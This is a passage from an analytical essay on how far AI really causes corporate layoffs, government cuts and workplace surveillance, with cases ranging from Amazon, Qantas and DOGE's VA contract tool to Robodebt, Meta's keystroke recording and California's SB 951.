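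But over-hiring doesn't explain everything either. Block had already shed about 3,000 jobs between the end of 2023 and February 2026. If it was only correcting an old mistake, it's not obvious why it needed to cut another 40% of its staff at once. Dorsey's belief in AI may have made the cut larger or brought it forward, in which case at least some of the losses would be anticipatory cuts. It's also possible that he had wanted a much smaller company for years and saw AI as a good opportunity to announce it.

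This evidence can't settle the claim. If Block kept launching products and serving customers with 6,000 people, that would be consistent with Dorsey's account, but also with Block having had too many employees. A better test would compare Block's teams. If teams that made heavy use of the new tools coped with the cuts while teams that barely used them fell behind, AI would be a more likely explanation than overstaffing. Block would have to publish that comparison or let a researcher make it.

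### Amazon's two explanations

Amazon's case is different because its chief executive, Andy Jassy, later gave a reason other than AI. In June 2025 he told staff that he expected the corporate workforce to shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company". Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October and 16,000 more in January 2026. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reports that after the October round, Jassy attributed those cuts to "culture" and to extra layers of management added during years of rapid growth.

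Jassy's June memo was a forecast, made four months before the first round of cuts, so it doesn't contradict his later explanation. Dylan's statement to Quartz that Jassy had linked the cuts to AI and then "walked it back" is therefore too strong. The change of emphasis still matters, because many readers of the memo would naturally have assumed that the October cuts were the ones Jassy had predicted.

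The later explanation is plausible. Companies that grow quickly accumulate managers, and a tool that writes code or drafts documents doesn't obviously replace a layer of management. Amazon wasn't in financial trouble either, and its cloud computing business had just grown by 24%. Still, an employer may prefer to talk about culture because employees dislike hearing that software will replace them, so Jassy's word alone can't rule out a role for AI.

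The cost of AI could also have contributed to the layoffs. Amazon said in early 2026 that it expected to spend more than $200 billion that year on data centers and other long-term investments, 60% more than the year before. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, or about 3% of the planned spending and 8% of the increase. The layoffs therefore can't have paid for much of the investment, though managers under pressure to offset its cost might have looked for savings everywhere.

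There is little evidence that AI had already taken over the work of these 30,000 people. Outsiders cannot tell whether they would have kept their jobs if Amazon had not been investing so heavily in AI.

### Qantas and the move to India

On November 10, 2026, the Australian airline Qantas announced that a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, would affect about 850 corporate jobs, equal to about 3% of its Australian workforce of 28,000. The first changes, due by mid-2027, will affect finance, procurement, human resources and marketing. According to Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026), chief executive Vanessa Hudson said the partnership would involve "fundamentally redesigning" the work behind the airline, with AI and automation in a central role.

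Qantas also said that Accenture's teams in India would do most of the work, that some of it would stay in Australia, and that automation and AI would transform the services further "over time" (Xinhua, *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal*, 2026). The company's own statement therefore answers the fourth and fifth questions. People will still do the work, but for a different employer and mostly in another country.

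In *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026), Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why Qantas first needs to transfer the work to other people if AI is making these jobs redundant. The Australian Services Union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Qantas replied that it would consult the unions and was focusing on finding other roles for those affected, but it didn't address the accusation of AI washing.

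One possible reply to Gal is that the move to India is a step toward automation. Hudson told staff that Qantas still relies on more than 1,000 old applications that "were not designed to work together", according to IANS's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026). Work spread across so many systems is hard to automate, and an outside firm might need to take it over and standardize it before AI could do much of it. If so, Qantas might not have chosen Accenture without the promise of AI.

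The airline's finances suggest a simpler reason. Its annual profit had fallen by about 20% to A$1.29 billion, even though revenue rose. High fuel prices had cut its profit by A$420 million, and it had canceled a A$150 million share buyback, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). Its stated aims were to "simplify" corporate functions and "reduce duplication", according to an internal memo quoted in Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026). A company with rising costs could have those aims, and want cheaper labor, without any interest in AI.

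Qantas's statements earlier in the year don't help its credibility. In August the Australian Financial Review reported that Qantas was in advanced talks to outsource up to 1,000 jobs to India. Qantas told Information Age that its talks with Accenture were at an early stage and that it had made no decisions. The union said Qantas had assured it there was no plan to send Australian jobs abroad. Plans can change in three months, and the assurance comes from the union's account, but the eventual deal closely matched the newspaper's report.

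Qantas's own description of the deal contradicts the claim that AI has taken over the work of 850 people, if that is what its "AI overhaul" means. The broader claim, that the prospect of AI persuaded Qantas to make the deal, can't yet be confirmed or ruled out. The case of Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, shows how hard the two claims are to separate. Telstra formed a joint venture with Accenture in 2025 to speed up its use of AI. In 2026 it announced another 200 job cuts at the venture, with some of the roles moving to India.

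The number of people Accenture needs for the work after 2027 would be informative. If it starts with 700 people in India and has only 200 two years later, while Qantas processes as many invoices as before, AI would be a likely reason for the 500 lost jobs. But those would be Accenture jobs in India, so they would probably not appear in any count of layoffs at Qantas.

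## Governments that cite AI when they cut staff, grants and services

On October 26, 2026, the Dutch government announced that it would cut 25,000 civil service jobs, roughly 15% of the total, in an AI-led efficiency drive. It expects to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The government expects AI to do some of the work of the people who leave. The Trump administration used AI differently in early 2025, to help decide which contracts and grants to cancel.

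People often confuse three claims about cuts like these: that AI makes a cut possible because software will do the work, that AI chose what to cut, and that an AI error took away a job, grant or payment that the government's own policy would have let someone keep. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a chatbot can choose which grants to end without doing any of the work those grants paid for.

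### How to test each claim

The order of events helps show whether AI made a cut possible. If ministers set a savings target before anyone had estimated what AI could do, AI didn't determine the size of the cut, although it may have made the target easier to defend. As with companies, rehiring soon afterwards suggests AI wasn't doing the work of the staff who were cut.

Software could have chosen the cuts only if it ran before officials decided on them. An outsider also needs to know how closely officials followed its output. Suppose software flags 200 of an agency's 1,000 contracts. If officials cancel 150 of the flagged contracts and 10 of the others, the software probably influenced their decisions a good deal, although they might have picked many of the same contracts without it. If they cancel 30 of the flagged contracts and 120 of the others, they have canceled 15% of each group, and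 the flag made no visible difference.

Running the software again with the same instructions can help find the cause of an error. If it produces a different list each time, some of the choices were close to random. If the list stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the instructions, the data or a consistent weakness of the model, and changing these one at a time can show which.

A budget can fix the size of a cut while software determines who is affected. Suppose an agency has to end 100 grants, and its software and its staff would agree on 60 of them. If the agency follows the software, it ends 40 grants that staff would have kept and keeps 40 that they would have ended. AI then changes the outcome for 80 grant holders but not the total. If the agency is instead told to end every grant that fits a description, AI can change the total too, because a tool that applies the description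 loosely will end more grants than a careful reader would.

### Savings that governments expect from AI

The Dutch government had a reason to shrink its workforce even without AI, because headcount rose by 41% between 2018 and 2025. If that figure covers the same staff as the planned 15% cut, the cut would still leave about 20% more people than in 2018 (1.41 × 0.85 ≈ 1.20). According to The Straits Times, Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, said that more hiring had followed earlier reductions and warned that AI can create work for officials. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests that people prepare with AI.

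France's government is giving an AI assistant to all public sector workers, but says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants. In a 10-month trial, the assistant cut the time workers spent on writing tasks by about 12% and on summarizing documents by 16%. Staff cuts therefore remain a political choice even when AI saves time.

The British government has published more of its reasoning than most governments. In January 2025, its *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitizing public services could bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4% to 7% of public sector spending. A written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), divides the total into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. About a fifth of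 the estimated benefit would therefore come from something other than automating tasks.

Officials had analyzed central government, the health service and the police, and scaled up the results to the whole public sector. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a note in which the minister responsible, Feryal Clark, called the £36 billion conservative and gave £72 billion as the upper bound. She did not say when the savings would arrive, and the government had not yet worked out what achieving them would cost. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

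The £45 billion estimate seems to have had little influence on budgets. A member of the House of Lords asked whether it was included in that spring's fiscal forecasts. Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, answered for the Treasury that the figure represented long-term potential and that judgments about the fiscal effects were for the independent forecaster. Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave much the same reason for leaving it out of the government's spending plans, and pointed instead to a requirement that every department save at least 5% by 2028–29. A common minimum is unlikely to be based on a study of what AI can do, since departments differ greatly in how much routine work they have. When the Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies in October 2026, it mentioned AI in places but gave no figure for the savings from it.

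The Government Digital Service, which runs much of the state's shared technology, has since estimated cost savings and the value of freed staff time separately. Its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) puts the potential benefit of AI in the civil service at £6.3 billion a year. Only £1.1 billion of that (17%) comes from lower costs. The other £5.2 billion is the value of staff time that AI could free for other work. A civil servant who drafts letters faster costs taxpayers the same unless the department removes a post. The £1.1 billion equals 5.3% of estimated salary spending, so if all of it came from removing posts at average pay, a civil service of just over 500,000 people would lose about 27,000.

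Even these figures describe what AI might do. The Government Digital Service had a language model score more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 job descriptions, so its estimate is an exposure score converted into money. The Service also equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. One of those numbers must be wrong, or the hours must cover a much shorter period than the money.

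The government's best-known evidence from actual use is a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, called that figure "curiously specific" in a letter to a senior Cabinet Office official (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). He presumed that the participants had estimated their own savings, and asked how the government would turn saved minutes into benefits that exceeded the cost of licenses, training and security. The question is fair because the savings are spread across many employees, and a manager would have to reorganize the work of about 17 people to free one full-time post.

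Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told members of Parliament that the £45 billion would be very difficult to achieve without "pretty meaningful headcount reductions" or lower capital spending, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. If he is right, the job cuts are at least as much a way to reach the savings as a result of AI. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee gave the £45 billion claim as an example of unsupported "hype", according to *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the committee's report.

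It may be hard to tell later whether AI produced the savings. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) found that departments focus on controlling overall spending and don't understand their costs in detail. Without a detailed record of what a service cost before AI was introduced, a department can credit AI with savings that came from leaving posts empty or doing less.

There are also arguments for a smaller civil service that don't depend on AI. It has grown by more than a third in a decade, and opposition parties promise to reverse the increase. In July 2026, Labour's Andy Burnham said the civil service must become "smaller and more strategic" as the cabinet set out plans to change how local areas raise and receive money, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says* (2026). Moving responsibilities out of London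 could reduce the number of central officials whether or not AI does any of their work.

### What DOGE's software chose

Challenger left the 293,753 job cuts it attributed to DOGE in 2025 out of its AI total. It also left out another 20,976 at companies and nonprofits that followed from lost federal funding, as Blumenfeld reported. This makes sense for a count of lost jobs, because the US administration had decided to shrink the government before it used AI and would have done so without it. But we can't tell from the DOGE label whether software determined which contractors or nonprofits lost their money.

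Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for DOGE on March 17, 2025. The next day, he wrote a tool that used AI models to find contracts the VA could cancel and labeled them "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and interviewed him.

AI did not start the campaign. In February, President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and DOGE was already identifying VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. Employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. AI may still have widened the search. Lavingia thought nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days (the VA puts the number at 76,000). Without his tool, officials would have had to examine fewer contracts,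 miss the deadline or find some other crude way to choose.

How far officials followed the list is much less clear. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA said it had canceled nearly 600 contracts in all, while Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's own lists, according to ProPublica. Reporters could confirm that at least two dozen of the canceled contracts were on Lavingia's list. That overlap is weak evidence of the tool's influence, because if the VA had canceled 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 flagged.

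The true overlap could be far larger, since the VA has not disclosed a complete and accurate list. But even if all 655 canceled contracts had been on Lavingia's list, officials would have canceled only about a third of what the tool recommended, so they were not simply following its advice, at least by the time of those counts. The evidence shows that AI proposed cuts, but not how many it caused.

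AI's role in selecting what to cut is clearer in the case of the humanities grants. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, told grant recipients it was canceling their funding. DOGE had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Three months before the cancellations, Trump had ordered the government to end DEI programs. His order targeted a kind of program rather than a fixed number of grants, so how ChatGPT applied the term "DEI" may have affected how many recipients lost their money, as well as which ones. Measuring that effect would require people who know the field to classify the same grants without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

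### Where the tool's errors came from

The VA tool's mistakes are better documented than its influence. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Any savings figure based on those values would have been far too high. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values.

Some of the errors came from the model and others from what Lavingia gave it. He used an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it, and showed it only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. He also asked it to extract contract values that were already available in public databases. According to ProPublica, he told the model to spare "direct patient care" without explaining what hospitals need to provide it. The model therefore flagged internet service as too far removed from patients.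 It also flagged maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, after finding no details of that contract.

A better model might have read the dollar values correctly, but it would still have struggled to judge from a few opening pages whether a price was reasonable. More than 500 contracts ended up on the list because the instructions described certain services as easy for VA employees to take over. But the VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and the administration aimed to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 staff, a conflict no model could have resolved.

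The tool's errors also tended toward flagging too many contracts, partly because people had pushed it to flag more. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to earlier mistakes addressed cases where the model had flagged too few. Lavingia guessed that one set of instructions came after someone at DOGE complained that the tool wasn't "being aggressive enough". If people correct a tool only when it flags too few contracts, the extra ones it flags are partly the result of their preference.

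Lavingia published a version of the script, so a researcher with the contracts could test these explanations by giving a current model the same instructions. If it still flagged the ceiling lifts, the likely cause would be poor instructions or missing text. If it did not, the old model would account for more of the error.

### Robodebt, a failure without AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did great harm with ordinary arithmetic. The government used it to demand repayment from welfare recipients whose reported income didn't match their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave annual totals. The government often divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

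Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would assume she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and could bill her for an overpayment, even though she had reported her income correctly.

The Robodebt software applied the rule it was built to apply and would have produced the same false debt every time it ran, though people often call the scheme an algorithmic failure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the harm to decisions by people. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that calculating debts from averaged income would not be consistent with the law. The proposal still went to cabinet with an assurance that it needed no new legislation and a promise of more than A$1 billion in savings.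 Officials kept the scheme going after tribunal members had rejected debts based on averaging. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful claims at more than A$1.7 billion, against about 433,000 people.

### Blaming the software

American officials have defended their use of AI in two almost opposite ways. At the VA, they say that people made the decisions. Press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each contract several times before the department cancels it. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia likewise said that no contract ended without human review and that he would never recommend simply doing what his code suggested.

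In the humanities case, the government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument and ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and wrote that using it did not excuse the government's conduct, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website.

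The VA's defense is the stronger of the two, because a careful reviewer can stop a bad recommendation from doing harm. That protection depends on whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reject a recommendation. VA staff told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The department's best evidence would be a record of which flagged contracts reviewers kept, and why. Even good reviewers can be influenced by the order of a list, and Lavingia put the "munchable" contracts at the top, where they were probably more likely to attract attention.

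Some experts who examined the tool thought the VA should not have used AI for this at all. Waldo Jaquith, a former Obama appointee who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department, called it "absolutely the wrong tool". That criticism applies to the people who chose the tool, but the tool can still be a cause of harm. One of the canceled contracts on Lavingia's list was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. If officials would have overlooked that contract without the list, the AI caused its loss. The officials caused it too, since the contract would also have survived if they had ignored the list.

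Automation made a difference in Robodebt in the same way. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. By late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove the government wrong. People chose the unlawful rule, but they could not have applied it to nearly as many cases without automation.

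## Surveillance justified by AI

Camera footage is usually of no use until someone watches it, and paying people to watch it is expensive. AI can do some of this work, so it can cause surveillance in the way automation caused harm in Robodebt, by letting officials do far more of what they had already chosen to do.

AI can also be the reason for the surveillance, as when a company records people to train a model. Sometimes "AI" is just a label for human reviewers or ordinary software. In each case, it helps to ask how much of the surveillance would have happened without AI.

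### When AI makes watching affordable

Suppose a city wants to monitor 1,000 cameras around the clock. If one person can follow 10 screens, the city needs 100 people on duty at any time. Keeping one seat filled all week takes about five employees, so the city needs 500 employees. At €40,000 each, they cost €20 million a year.

Now suppose that software costs €1,000 a year per camera and sends its alerts to four reviewers on duty. The software costs €1 million and the 20 reviewers cost €800,000, for a total of €1.8 million.

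With a budget of €5 million, a city could have watched 250 cameras without AI, so AI caused the monitoring of the other 750. If the city would have paid the full €20 million anyway, AI adds no surveillance, but it saves the city money and 480 people lose their jobs or are never hired.

The saving depends on how often the software is wrong. If checking an alert takes a minute, four reviewers on duty at all times can handle 5,760 alerts a day, or about six per camera. If the software produces 60 alerts per camera a day, the city needs about 42 reviewers on duty and the total rises to €9.4 million. The city with €5 million could no longer afford to monitor every camera.

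### The Paris Olympics

France tried such software at the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. A law of May 2023 allowed it at sports, recreational and cultural events where the size of the crowd or other circumstances put people at risk of terrorism or serious harm. The law did not allow facial recognition. *Vidéosurveillance Intelligente*, a briefing from the engineering school Mines Paris, says the practical aim was to make security officers' work easier by automatically analyzing images they could already lawfully collect. AI could therefore change how much footage the authorities examined, but they didn't need AI to record it.

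The software could look for eight kinds of event, from abandoned luggage to weapons. An independent committee that the law had set up, the Comité d’évaluation, in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images* (2025), found that its performance varied greatly with the task, the operator and the position of the camera:

- **Entering a forbidden area or moving in the wrong direction.** The results were generally satisfactory.
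- **Crowd density.** The results were mixed, and the software had trouble counting large numbers of people.
- **Sudden crowd movements, falls and fires.** The results were less convincing.
- **Abandoned objects.** The software produced many false alarms. At SNCF, the national railway, it raised 270 alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful.

At that rate, SNCF's staff had to check about 13 alerts to find a useful one. That may be acceptable for a possible bomb in a station, but it would not be worth the effort for less serious incidents.

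The Games passed without a major attack, but tens of thousands of police officers were also there, so this is little evidence that the software worked. An Assemblée nationale report credited long preparation, an unprecedented mobilization of people and restrictions on individuals, as well as new technology. According to *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026), neither members of parliament nor the evaluation committee thought the algorithms had contributed significantly to security.

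The system's users viewed it more favorably, and the Sénat reported praise from the Paris police, SNCF, the transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The Sénat judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it, but saw several reasons to extend the trial. Inconclusive results are a reasonable argument for a better test, but not for more of the same test, because any trial too small to give an answer could then continue indefinitely.

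The original authorization ran until the end of March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended. Parliament tried to extend it into 2027 through a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the clause because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put an extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games. An Assemblée nationale opinion on that bill cautioned that what had worked in 2024 might not fully carry over to 2030.

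### Recording employees to train AI

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their work computers. Its Model Capability Initiative captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of approved apps and websites, according to *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta confirmed the program, and a spokesperson said that building agents to help people with everyday computer tasks required "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for any other purpose.

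Employees were not reassured. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that one asked whether they could opt out, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered that they could not on a company laptop. The company said it would not use the data in performance reviews. But in the same week it confirmed plans to lay off about 8,000 people, and Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". Even if the data did not affect their reviews, staff had reason to fear that they were training their replacements.

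On June 22, Meta paused the program after finding that anyone at the company could read some of the data. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reported that more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap the program. By then Meta had suspended the program but not canceled it, and said participation would be optional if it returned. It had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data.

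If Meta's account is true, AI caused this surveillance even if no AI system ever analyzed a keystroke, because the company wanted the recordings to build agents. An employer could use "AI training" as an excuse to check who is working hard, but there is no good evidence that Meta did. The performance data in the leak doesn't show it, because a program that takes screenshots will capture whatever managers have on their screens.

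The exposure was an ordinary security failure that could have happened with any large store of private records, but this store would not have existed without the plan to train AI. The OECD's *Meta's Employee Monitoring for AI Training Sparks Privacy Concerns and Staff Protests* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the program in April as a "hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but nobody had reported any. That classification looks out of date after the leak two months later.

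### Human reviewers behind an automatic system

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" technology let shoppers take goods and leave without going to a checkout. Cameras and shelf sensors tracked what each person took, and Amazon charged them afterwards. In April 2024, as Amazon was removing the system from most of its Fresh grocery stores in the US, the technology news site The Information reported that the system had relied on more than 1,000 people in India. According to the report, about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50.

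Amazon disputed this. It said the staff mainly labeled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the software couldn't tell what someone had taken. The two accounts differ on how much of the work AI did, but in both, people watched footage of shoppers.

AI was still a cause of the filming, because Amazon would hardly have installed the cameras if it had expected to employ people to watch every shopper forever. But calling the system automatic hid the human involvement, which shoppers might care about. Some people don't mind a program tracking them around a shop but would object to a stranger doing it, and others may feel the opposite. Both groups need to know whether a program or a person is watching.

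### Student visas and the credit given to AI

In March 2025, senior US State Department officials told Axios about "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. They said it would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. By the end of the month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had revoked perhaps 300 visas.

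AI could plausibly have widened the search, since reading that many accounts by hand would take a large staff. But at a trial that July, Peter Hatch, an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified that a team of analysts had worked through more than 5,000 people. He said most of them were listed by Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on between 100 and 200 of the 5,000. Analysts could therefore have found most of these people without AI, because activists had already compiled the list.

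People, not software, made the policy of treating protest as a reason for deportation. In September 2025, federal judge William Young ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment. A perfectly accurate system would have increased the harm by finding more people whose speech the Constitution protected.

A larger group of students lost their legal status that spring through an ordinary database search rather than AI. Immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a federal crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. Many of the students had only minor offenses or dismissed charges. The government terminated thousands of student records before reversing course in April.

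### Whether workers mind AI more than a human monitor

AI monitoring could be worse for workers than the same monitoring by a person, or it could just be more common. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested the first possibility in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), which reports four experiments with about 1,200 people in total. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while either a person or what they believed was an AI system monitored them. Those who thought AI was watching criticized the monitoring more and performed worse. In another experiment, people imagined working in a call center. They felt less autonomy under AI monitoring and were more inclined to resist it, but less so when told that its purpose was to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

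Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast had found nearly the opposite in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021). Their participants were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved people, because they expected a machine to judge them less. The results are easier to reconcile if people dislike being judged more than being tracked. A machine that only gives feedback can feel less intrusive than a supervisor, while one that grades people can feel worse, perhaps because they can't explain themselves to it.

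These experiments are good evidence about short tasks and imagined jobs, but no participant's livelihood depended on the outcome. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues covered electronic monitoring more broadly, much of it without modern AI. It found slightly more stress among monitored workers and no evidence that monitoring improved performance.

Comparing identical monitoring by AI and by people also leaves out the increase in the amount of monitoring, which may be AI's largest effect. Suppose a call center supervisor can listen to 2% of calls, while software can score all of them. Even if workers dislike being scored by software exactly as much as being heard by a supervisor, AI has increased the number of monitored calls fiftyfold.

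### What a rule on AI leaves out

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on technology at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Two of them concern surveillance. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented both as part of the state's AI framework, although only one, as worded, depends on whether the employer uses AI.

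The AI-specific law, Assembly Bill 1883, bars employers from using a surveillance tool "that uses artificial intelligence" to infer employees' emotional states or to collect data from their nervous systems. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), allows a penalty of up to $500 per violation and exempts some aviation and defense work. It explicitly leaves employers free to use surveillance tools for anything else.

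The bill was broader in May. That version, summarized in California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), covered surveillance tools whether or not they used AI. It would also have stopped employers from drawing conclusions about people from the way they walk, or inferring whether they were taking part in legally protected activity. By narrowing the bill to AI, legislators left out the same intrusion by other means. Suppose an employer films its staff through their webcams:

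| What the employer does with the video | Under AB 1883 | Under a ban on filming staff by webcam |
|---|---|---|
| AI rates each employee's mood | Illegal | Illegal |
| Contractors watch and rate each employee's mood | Legal | Illegal |
| The company keeps the video to train an AI agent | Legal | Illegal |

The second row also means that an employer that once exaggerated its use of AI to impress investors might now prefer to say that people do the work. An inspector would have to find out how the product works before knowing whether the law applies, and the Amazon dispute shows how hard that can be from outside the company.

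The other surveillance law, Assembly Bill 1331, mostly avoids this problem. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), employers may not use surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms, with a few exceptions, such as checking when someone enters and leaves. The ban applies whether AI analyzes the recording, a manager watches it or nobody looks at it. But it covers only bathrooms, so Meta could record every keystroke employees make at their desks without breaking either law.

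Another California bill, AB 2027, came closer to addressing Meta's program. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027* (2026), the April version would have banned employers from using workers' personal information to train AI to "replicate, automate, or replace" their jobs. The ban covered only training for that purpose, so its effect would have depended on whose description of the purpose a court believed. Meta says its agents will help people complete tasks, while many of its employees expect the agents to replace them.

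A rule on collecting data is easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a recording exists. Platformer reports that privacy laws and worker protections kept Meta from running its keystroke-recording program in Europe. Meta had the same AI plans on both continents, so the difference in the law determined whose keystrokes it recorded.

There is a good argument for AI-specific rules too. A broad ban on recording could stop an employer from using cameras to prevent accidents, and inferring emotions from faces is dubious enough to justify its own rule. A limit on collection would also have done little in Paris, where the authorities already had the right to film. A law to restrain that kind of surveillance also has to limit what they may do with the footage.

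## Laws and courts that make employers account for AI's role

A law that makes employers disclose job losses caused by AI has to specify how large a part AI must have played for a loss to count. US legislators have tried several standards, from AI being the only cause to AI playing any part. The choice of standard can make the count many times larger or smaller, even if every employer answers honestly.

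### One layoff under four standards

Suppose a company lays off 100 of the 400 people at one office in a single month, after losing a big client and introducing AI software. Its managers go through the 100 jobs and record how much the software influenced each decision:

| The software's part in the decision | Jobs |
|---|---|
| The only reason | 10 |
| The main reason, ahead of the lost client | 25 |
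| A substantial reason, but behind the lost client | 30 |
| A minor reason | 15 |
| No part | 20 |

The company reports 10 job losses if AI has to be the whole cause, 35 if it has to be at least the main cause, 65 if it only has to be a substantial cause, and 80 if any part is enough.

None of these necessarily matches the number of jobs lost because of AI, since losing the client might have ended some of the same jobs anyway.

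### How California's bill changed

California's Senate Bill 951 moved between these standards during 2026. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote it and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. An early version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. This rule applied when AI was the cause "in whole or primarily", according to the law firm Ogletree. Employers would also have had to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation "directly and primarily due to" AI, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

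By June 22, Reyes had shortened the notice to 60 days and raised the threshold to 50 workers in any 30-day period. AI now had to be the sole cause of a layoff or an end to hiring. Burns (2026) told employers in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* to keep records of who supplied their AI systems, because this version would have made them name the supplier. But few employers would have had to file anything. The company in the example would have reported 35 job losses under the early version and none under the June version, since AI was the sole cause of only 10 of its 100 cuts.

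The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, wrote that sole causation was "nearly impossible to establish" and that none of more than 160 layoff notices in New York had blamed AI alone. The notices are poor evidence, because New York's form asks only whether automation contributed and employers still left the box empty. But the broader point was right. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, agrees that AI is unlikely ever to be the only reason for a layoff. The group's complaint led Reyes to accept an amendment that widened the standard to "in whole or in substantial part", so the bill would count more layoffs.

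The same amendments moved the layoff rules into Cal/WARN, California's existing layoff notice law. The rules no longer covered independent contractors or public employers, and they no longer included a "right of first bid", which would have given workers displaced by AI priority for other jobs at the same company.

### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed the final version on September 30, 2026. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, adds to notices that employers already had to file. Cal/WARN covers sites with at least 75 workers, and employers there must give 60 days' notice before they lay off 50 or more people within 30 days, close the site or move it at least 100 miles. If AI or other automation is a whole or substantial cause, the notice must now begin with the words "This notice is for a technology displacement". It must also give:

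- the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs that are "substantially due" to the technology
- the job functions that the technology will automate
- the category or type of AI or other system, though not its supplier

The state's Employment Development Department has to publish summaries of these notices, along with a statewide summary every quarter.

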